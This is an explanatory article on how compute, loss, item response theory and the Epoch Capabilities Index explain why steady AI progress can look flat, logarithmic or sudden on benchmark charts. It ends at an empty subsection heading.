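# Why steady gains in AI ability can look logarithmic or sudden on benchmarks

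## Compute, loss, benchmarks and accuracy

Large language models are programs that predict text, and people use them to answer questions, write software and do mathematics. Researchers judge these models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. To find a trend, they plot accuracy against release date or against compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They often draw conflicting conclusions from these charts, even about the same models.

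Progress from one model to the next can appear to have stalled on one benchmark and jumped on another. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 89.6% on MMMLU, a general-knowledge test in many languages, compared with 89.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% and GPT-5.1 scored 17.6%.

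Two later OpenAI announcements, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), continue the series. GPQA Diamond, in the middle column, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.1% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 85.0% |
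| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 95.0% |

Over the whole run, the GPQA Diamond score moved by 8 points and the ARC-AGI-2 score by 77. The first step on ARC-AGI-2 was 35 points and the last was 2.5, so by the end its curve looked nearly as flat as GPQA Diamond's.

OpenAI also reported that scores on a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, rose from 7.8% to 99.9% between the last two models. In this test, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Some of that jump comes from the test conditions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the test's makers, ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with their standard harness (the software that passes the task to the model and carries its notes forward) and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI notes changed settings for Astra and mentions none for the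 older model. Still, 62.7% is far above 7.8%, and ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change".

### Training and loss

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the numbers that training changes, have random values. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network would have given that token a higher probability. The actual token then joins the context, whatever the network predicted, and the process repeats at the next position. Modern models train on trillions of tokens this way, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Developers then train the models to follow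 instructions and solve problems.

Loss is the average error of these predictions. The error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, 2.30 for one tenth and 4.61 for one hundredth. Researchers average this error over text kept out of the training data, and a lower loss is better. A model with a loss of 2.30 does about as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over ten candidates at every step. Loss also depends on how each model's text is divided into tokens, so comparisons between models need care.

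Loss falls in a very regular way as compute grows. Over a wide range of budgets it follows a power law with a floor:

L = A·C^(−b) + E

Here L is loss, C is compute, and E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because most sentences could continue in more than one way. A sets the size of the reducible part of the loss, and b, a positive number well below 1, sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows.

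Van Duijn and colleagues give constants from a 2022 study, best known for the Chinchilla model, that fitted them to more than 400 models. If a developer always splits compute in the best way between the size of the model and the amount of text, those constants give roughly L = 1,070·C^(−0.1535) + 1.69. Loss is then 2.33 at 10²¹ operations, 2.14 at 10²² and 2.01 at 10²³. (Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations, or six for each pairing of its 70 billion parameters with its 1.4 trillion training tokens.) The first tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.19 and the next by 0.13, but every tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining gap between loss and its floor of 1.69. Halving that gap takes about ninety times the compute.

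Such a curve shows the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. The usual method, described in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026), is to keep only the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute and fit the formula to those runs. Many commercial models lie above the curve by design. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 in the Chinchilla rule of thumb, because a small model is cheaper to run.

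OpenAI researchers fitted a power law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used it to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on an internal body of code, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that a power law also fits loss against the amount of training data better than an exponential curve does, with a mean squared error 50 to 100 times smaller. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the power law as a local empirical model, since its slope differs between experimental regimes.

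The estimate of the exponent b is less robust than the curve's shape because it depends on the floor, E. An analyst who leaves out E can easily underestimate b by more than a factor of two, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports one fit in which b was 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one, and the curve with the floor matched the data almost perfectly. The apparent pace of progress therefore depends on the analyst's choice of floor, even for the most regular curve in the field.

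### What a benchmark score is

Every accuracy figure is calculated from a table of right and wrong answers. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, use the example of 100 models and 1,000 questions, with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) in each cell. A model's accuracy is the average of its row. This average doesn't show which questions the model got right, so two models at 60% may have solved quite different ones.

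Truong and Koyejo distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is a score, and people can use it to measure temperature only because they understand how heat expands mercury. Similarly, researchers can use accuracy to measure latent ability, an unobserved quantity inferred from many answers, only if they understand how accuracy depends on it.

Benchmark scores also depend on how the test is scored and run. Most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong with no partial credit, so a long solution with one slip at the end earns zero. Random guessing earns about 25% on four-option questions and almost nothing on the AIME mathematics competition, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Extra attempts raise scores. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI reports 88.0% for Astra in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Using more computation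 during the test also raises scores. With the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize measured 17.5% for Astra at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Scores also vary by chance. On a test of 200 questions, a model with 95% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is more than the 1.4-point gap between the last two models on GPQA Diamond in the table above.

Accuracy also has a ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest observed. If they are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation. The distinction matters because a line that is flat near the top may reflect only the limits of the test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers direct evidence that models can still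 differ in capability after their scores converge. The researchers took questions that the models had already answered correctly, had a language model compare the written solutions in pairs, and used the comparisons to predict performance on harder tasks. Their prediction error was 5.27 times smaller than that of a baseline built on benchmark accuracy.

### Logarithmic axes

Equal distances represent equal amounts on an ordinary axis (10, 20, 30) and equal multiples on a logarithmic one (1, 10, 100). Researchers usually plot compute logarithmically because the amount used to train models varies by factors of thousands or millions, and an ordinary axis would crowd all but the largest training runs against the left edge.

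Suppose models score 40% at 10²¹ operations, 50% at 10²² and 60% at 10²³. The three points lie on a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic axis, so progress looks steady. But the first ten-point gain took an extra 9 × 10²¹ operations, and the second took an extra 9 × 10²². A straight line on such a chart means each equal gain requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor, here ten. When compute is on an ordinary axis, the same points form a curve that flattens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar relationship for AI in general in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it".

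A straight line on a logarithmic vertical axis means exponential growth. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. In METR's original data, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. This growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis the curve stays near zero for years and then rises steeply, with half of its final height coming in the last seven months.

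A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Researchers often subtract the floor E from the loss before plotting it, so that the remainder falls along a line with slope −b.

### Odds and log-odds

A one-point gain in accuracy removes a larger share of a model's errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes one in fifty. Odds and log-odds show this difference. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.

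| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

A rise from 1% to 10% is only 9 percentage points, but in log-odds it is 2.40, slightly more than a rise from 10% to 50%. The log-odds scale is symmetrical around 50% and unbounded, so a score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite value on it.

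On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 gained 11.7 points over GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol then gained another 7.5. The second gain is smaller in points but slightly larger in log-odds, at 0.78 compared with 0.72. The last gain, to Astra, is smaller on both scales, at 2.5 points and 0.43 in log-odds. A weakness of log-odds is that a single question can change them a lot when a score is near 0% or 100%. On a test of 200 questions, going from 198 right answers to 199 adds 0.70, almost as much as the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

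### Two claims about shape

Sudden emergence is the claim that some abilities are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly once size or compute passes a threshold. Its proponents also say that the rise could not have been predicted from the smaller models' results.

Diminishing returns is the claim that each increase in compute brings less improvement than the one before. People who hold this view expect progress to slow unless developers keep multiplying their spending.

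Calling progress logarithmic or sudden is a claim about the shape of a curve, which depends on both axes. The loss figures from the Chinchilla constants drop steeply and then level off when plotted against compute on an ordinary axis. They bend more gently against the logarithm of compute, and they form a straight line when the floor is subtracted from the loss and both axes are logarithmic. The horizontal axis can also show release date. If developers multiply their compute by about the same factor every year, equal steps in time are equal steps in the logarithm of compute, so a steady line by date hides exponential growth in compute.

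The choice of vertical axis matters as much. In the essay that tied intelligence to the logarithm of resources, Altman also said that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". If he is right about both, a chart of intelligence against resources flattens, while a chart of value against resources can climb more and more steeply for the same models.

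## Item response theory: how ability becomes a success rate

A teacher cannot compare pupils who sat different exams by their marks alone, because 50% on a hard exam may take more ability than 70% on an easy one. Item response theory deals with this by putting people's ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. The further a person's ability is above a question's difficulty, the more likely they are to answer it correctly.

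Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the simplest version of item response theory in 1960. In the United States, Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service and the statistician Allan Birnbaum developed versions with more parameters, and a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick collected this work. AI researchers applied the theory by treating an AI system as the person taking the test and a task as the question, or item. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), for example, an item could be a whole video game.

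### The one-parameter model

Rasch's formula for the success rate is

P = σ(θ − b)

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the AI model and b is the difficulty of the item. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit above the difficulty it succeeds 73% of the time, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. One, two and three units below, it succeeds 27%, 12% and 5% of the time. The graph of success rate against ability is an S-shaped response curve, steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends.

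The same relationship is a straight line on the log-odds scale, because the log-odds of success equal θ − b. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, on every item. For example, two models with abilities 1 and 0 succeed 73% and 50% of the time on an item of difficulty 0, and 12% and 5% of the time on an item of difficulty 3. The gap shrinks from 23 points to 7, but the stronger model's odds are 2.72 times the weaker model's on both items, because difficulty cancels out of the ratio. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, explains that this lets researchers compare models that answered different questions, as long as they know how difficult the questions are and the formula fits the data.

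Rasch's formula also justifies the use of plain accuracy. If it holds, the number of right answers contains all the information about ability that the answers provide, regardless of which ones were right. Anyone who ranks models by accuracy alone implicitly relies on this, as the Stanford AIMS Lab points out. The assumption can be tested, because it implies that models that do better on the rest of the test should also do better on each item. Truong and colleagues searched nine benchmarks for items that broke this pattern. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were invalid. The faults included wrong answer keys and a grader that treated "$7.00" and "7" as different answers.

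The formula assumes that, at a given ability, success on one item does not change the chance of success on another. Questions about the same reading passage can violate this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may miss them all.

### The link to Elo ratings

Chess ratings use the same formula with an opponent in place of the item. The chance that player i beats player j is σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) in the version Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Arpad Elo's system changes the unit so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of θ is therefore about 174 Elo points.

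A player rated 1600 has a 64% chance against one rated 1500. After each game, the system adds K × (result − expected result) to the player's rating. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and K is a step size that the organisers choose. If K is 20, the 1600 player gains 7.2 points for winning and loses 12.8 for losing. Over many games, ratings drift towards the values at which expected and actual results agree.

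Chatbot Arena ranks language models this way, based on users' choices between two models' replies. The opponent can also be a puzzle. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that chess puzzles have Elo ratings just as players do, and a puzzle's rating is its difficulty.

### Slope, guessing and ceilings

Rasch's formula gives every item a response curve of the same steepness. The two-parameter model, which *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) credits to Birnbaum and to Lord and Novick, adds a slope, a:

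P = σ(a(θ − b))

| Ability minus difficulty | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A steep item separates models well if their abilities lie close to its difficulty, and poorly if they don't. Response curves with different slopes also cross. At ability −1, the item with slope 2 in the table is harder than the one with slope 0.5, and at ability 1 it is easier. (Unequal slopes also make it less clear that ability has a real unit.)

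*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates when items have unequal slopes. For example, a test might have four items of difficulty 0, two with slope 2 and two with slope 0.5. If one model solves only the steep items and another solves only the shallow ones, both score 50%, but the most likely ability is 0.86 for the first model and −0.86 for the second. Success on a shallow item is weak evidence of ability because low-ability models often solve it too.

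The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for lucky guesses:

P = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

On a four-option question, the guessing rate c is about 0.25. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty then succeeds 62.5% of the time. With slope 1, a model two units below that difficulty succeeds 34% of the time, compared with 12% if guessing never helped.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) uses a version of the model with a fourth parameter, a ceiling below 100%. Benchmarks need this ceiling when their answer keys contain mistakes. If 4% of the keyed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 96%.

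### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Researchers start with only a table of right and wrong answers, without knowing the models' abilities or the questions' difficulties. If they knew the difficulties, they could estimate each model's ability by choosing the value of θ that makes its answers most probable. They could estimate the difficulties in the same way if they knew the abilities.

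The table is enough to estimate how much harder one item is than another. Suppose 60 models solve item 1 and fail item 2, while 20 do the opposite. Under Rasch's formula, the expected ratio of the first group to the second is e^(b₂ − b₁), whatever the models' abilities, because ability raises the odds on both items by the same factor. The observed ratio is 3, so item 2 is harder by about ln 3, or 1.10 units. Estimation software extends this approach to all items and models at once.

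Test answers determine abilities and difficulties only relative to one another. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to choose an origin and a unit, for example by setting the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. To put different tests on one scale, they also need some overlap in questions or test-takers. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) used answers to pre-test questions to link students who later took AI-written exams with students who took exams made from standardised-test questions.

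*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* assumes that abilities follow a bell curve and estimates a probability distribution for every parameter. It avoids the most obvious method, which is to search for the abilities and difficulties that together make the whole table most probable, because every added model brings another unknown ability, so the errors in the item estimates don't vanish however many models are included. The paper applies its method to the answers of 1,000 openly available models to 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Splitting the models at random into two groups of 500 and fitting each group separately gave two sets of difficulties with a correlation of 0.992.

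A researcher can measure an AI model's success rate on an item directly by giving it the same item a hundred times, with the model keeping no memory of earlier attempts. A pupil would remember the question, so exam boards see only one answer to it per pupil and have to infer the pupil's probability of answering correctly.

### From response curves to a benchmark curve

A model's expected accuracy on a benchmark is the average of its success rates on the items. For n items,

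expected accuracy at ability θ = [P₁(θ) + P₂(θ) + … + Pₙ(θ)] / n

Each item contributes 1 to the score with probability P and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is P. Adding these probabilities across all items gives the expected score at one level of ability, and repeating this at every level gives the benchmark curve. The curve's shape depends on the items' slopes and on how their difficulties are spread.

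Five models have abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each was trained with ten times the compute of the one before. This example assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of ability. The models take two benchmarks on which guessing never helps.

On benchmark A, every item has difficulty 0 and slope 2, so the benchmark curve is the same as the curve of a single item, σ(2θ). At ability 1, the success rate is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%.

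On benchmark B, every item has slope 1, and the difficulties are spread evenly from −5 to 5. A small version with eleven items, at −5, −4 and so on up to 5, shows what happens. A model of ability 0 has an expected score of 5.5 items. At ability 1, its success rate on each item becomes what it was on the next easier item. The total gains one nearly certain success (99.8%) and loses one nearly certain failure (0.7%), so it rises by almost exactly one item, or 9 percentage points. With a continuous spread of difficulties, the average becomes an integral:

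expected accuracy = [ln(1 + e^(θ+5)) − ln(1 + e^(θ−5))] / 10

At ability 1 this is (6.002 − 0.018)/10, or 59.8%.

| Compute (first model = 1) | Ability | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1.8% | 30.5% |
| 10 | −1 | 11.9% | 40.2% |
| 100 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 88.1% | 59.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 98.2% | 69.5% |

The models score about 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98% on A, and about 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% on B. The equal steps in ability between them raise the score on A by about 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points, and the score on B by about 10 points each time.

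### Where a test measures well

A test measures ability most precisely for models whose ability is near the difficulty of its items. When a model is almost certain to solve an item, or almost certain to fail it, the result doesn't narrow down the model's ability much. An item's information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving the item and a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. Information is largest when P is 50%. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately one over the square root of the total information from all items.

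If both benchmarks in the example have 100 items, the standard error of the middle model's estimated ability is 0.10 units on benchmark A and 0.32 on B. For the strongest and weakest models, the standard error rises to 0.38 on A and stays at 0.32 on B. Concentrating the items at one difficulty makes ability estimates more precise near that difficulty and less precise far from it.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to real benchmarks using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an ability scale on which recent leading models score around 150 or more. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a score of 50% would imply an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% would imply 176, give or take 4. The 4-point uncertainty is probably too large, because the post assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere,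 although, as it notes, they usually vary less near the extremes. With the index's own noise formula, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7 points, still more than double the uncertainty at 50%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since any one benchmark measures well only over a limited range, tracking progress over many years requires several of them on a common scale. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI, built the ECI for this purpose. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who had average scores for many benchmarks but no record of the answers to individual questions. They therefore treated each whole benchmark as one item:

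expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the two-parameter model with a percentage score in place of a right or wrong answer.

The slope of a benchmark's curve depends on both how steep its items are and how widely their difficulties are spread. The items of benchmark B in the example have slope 1, but a single logistic curve that matches B's curve at the middle has a slope of only about 0.4. The logistic curve fits closely over the range of the five models but less well further from the middle. At ability 5, a model would score 93% on B, while the logistic curve predicts 88%.

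Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, the forerunner of ARC-AGI-2, has a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model must gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. Benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the same model can get very different scores on them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini at an ECI of 142, with 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

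The benchmarks can be placed on one scale because they have models in common. The oldest language models would all score 0% on FrontierMath, and recent ones would all score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an early test of common sense. Models that were also tested on benchmarks of intermediate difficulty link these two extremes. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now gives totals of 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

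Epoch AI fixes the scale's origin and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Any two models with different abilities would have worked. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a single ECI value means nothing without others to compare it with. A model's value can also change when Epoch AI adds new data, because it estimates all the models and benchmarks together in every fit.

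Treating a benchmark as an item has drawbacks. A benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice, even though no answer had changed. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them and it is hard to tell from such scores where the curve will rise.

#### The Bayesian fit and scores of 100%

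The original method chose the parameters that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each parameter. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. The new fit starts from wide, flat prior distributions for capability and difficulty, and estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's plausible capability values with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed to set the scale, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

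The new fit assumes that scores scatter around their expected values according to a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 but not 0 or 1 themselves. Epoch AI therefore replaces scores of 100% with 99.9% and scores of 0% with 0.1% before fitting. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 17 November 2026) reports that the results depend on this choice.

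The choice matters because, on the log-odds scale, a perfect score is compatible with a wide range of capabilities. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model's expected score is 99% when its capability is 22 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% at 33 points, and 99.99% at 44. A model at any of these levels could score 100%. Even a model with a true success rate of 98% has a 36% chance of answering 50 questions without a mistake. The effect on a model's published ECI will usually be much smaller than these distances, because its other scores also constrain the estimate. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, but models that pass this filter keep their perfect scores, and the strongest models tend to have the most of them.

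### Small and unusual sets of models

Exams usually have many pupils and comparatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks tend to have few models and thousands of questions. The models' abilities may also form clusters instead of a bell curve. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested how well the theory works in this setting. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three common versions of the theory, and ran four estimation tools on the results across 18,000 conditions. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could measure the error in each estimate.

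The classical tools sometimes couldn't complete the calculation on large benchmarks. The faster tools could, but they gave unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Someone analysing a large benchmark with a few dozen models may therefore find that neither kind of tool gives usable results.

Estimating an item's difficulty precisely takes many models. Even if twenty models all have abilities exactly at the item's difficulty, and the slope is known to be 1, the standard error of the estimated difficulty is 0.45. That is substantial, because a model half a unit above the difficulty succeeds 62% of the time instead of 50%. With 1,000 models, the standard error falls to 0.06. It is larger for real sets of models, because many of them lie far from the item's difficulty and the slope is also unknown.

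The near-perfect agreement between the two halves of the MMLU data is consistent with this, since each half contained 500 models. Because both halves came from the same public leaderboard, the agreement shows that the difficulties were stable for that kind of model, but not that they would hold for another kind. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) stresses that the estimated parameters depend on who took the test, and that the theory cannot predict performance on items left out of the fit. A difficulty estimated from small open models may be wrong for a frontier model that reaches its answers differently.

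Many analyses also don't report how uncertain their estimates are. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* criticises earlier work on AI benchmarks for giving each ability and difficulty as a single number, and adds a method for attaching error estimates to an existing fit. The ECI now comes with uncertainty intervals. It also has more models than benchmarks, which makes it closer to a school exam, where students outnumber questions. But Jiang and colleagues simulated answers to individual items, so their results don't show how well a fit to whole-benchmark scores, like the ECI's, performs.

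### One ability or several

Every formula so far gives each model a single ability. That would be correct if models ranked in the same order on every task. Ho and colleagues write that a single number clearly cannot capture everything, but their formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

The remaining errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found that two components account for most of the variation between models. The larger one roughly matches the ECI. Burnham named the smaller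 one "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

A single scale does much worse when it includes people. Most people score nearly 100% on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many AI models show the reverse, so no single ordering of difficulty fits both groups. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four weights. A weighted sum of the abilities replaces θ, so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

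The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than the one-axis version, by about 1,000 points (± 33) on the researchers' measure of fit. The advantage might be smaller on AI models alone, because the data include human groups, which a single axis fits badly. The four-axis version is less stable, however. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and repeated runs disagreed about what the axes were. To get agreement, they had to assume that human experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and some forecasts of when AI will overtake people shifted by months or years as a result. The data are good evidence of more than one ability, but they are too sparse to identify the others with confidence.

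A dominant common factor can also arise without a single underlying skill. Among children aged 5 to 15, vocabulary and shoe size rise together because both increase with age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that model size plays a similar role in benchmark data. Leaderboards mix small models with very large ones, and larger models tend to do better on everything, so the main factor that standard methods extract appears to be a stand-in for size. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws. If Kearns is right, a single ability will predict scores well across models of very different sizes, but less well for models of similar size trained for different purposes.

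## How compute and loss relate to ability

Compute raises accuracy in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, a model with lower loss usually has more ability, and a model with more ability answers more questions correctly. The first step is the most predictable. Loss predicts ability fairly well for models that have only been pretrained to predict the next token, but poorly for many finished products, because developers add a lot of ability after pretraining. Ability predicts accuracy reliably on some benchmarks but not on others.

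### Compute and loss

Developers use the power law L = A·C^(−b) + E to forecast a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. The forecast assumes that only compute changes. Better training data or a better network design changes the constants, so models from different years usually lie on different curves.

Leading AI companies rarely publish their loss figures, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other. OpenAI calculates both on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training.

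Loss on this sample was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) is e^(−loss), which is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

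In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses by release date and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Because these figures show loss by date, they can't test the power law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Some of the improvement may come from better methods rather than more compute. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than 170 times the compute of Chinchilla, a 2022 model.

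The loss measurements also have problems. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) cautions that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If the same text becomes fewer, longer tokens, loss per token rises even when the model predicts the text equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The post is doubtful about this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small.

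### Ability and the logarithm of compute

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, linked compute to latent ability without using loss as an intermediate step. They worked with DataDecide, a collection of models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of text. The data included 6,612 checkpoints (copies of the models saved during training), each with results on 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks.

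The researchers estimated each checkpoint's ability with item response theory and observed that it rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

θ ≈ k·ln C + m

Here k is the gain in ability for each unit of ln C, and m is a constant. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same amount of ability, 2.3k. The five-model example in the previous section assumed this kind of relationship. The researchers then used the benchmark curve to convert ability into expected accuracy.

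This straight line also implies a relationship between ability and loss. The power law can be rearranged to ln C = [ln A − ln(L − E)]/b. Substituting this into the line for ability gives

θ ≈ constant − (k/b)·ln(L − E)

Ability then rises by the same amount each time the gap between loss and its floor, E, halves, so a given drop in loss adds more ability when loss is closer to E. In the earlier Chinchilla example, the drop in loss from 2.33 to 2.14 adds as much ability as the smaller drop from 2.14 to 2.01.

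To convert loss into ability this way, a researcher needs to know the floor. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss on OpenAI's code fell from 0.99 to 0.91. That removed 12% of the gap between loss and the floor if the floor is 0.3, and 21% if it is 0.6, so the implied gain in ability is almost twice as large with the higher floor.

#### How well the forecasts worked

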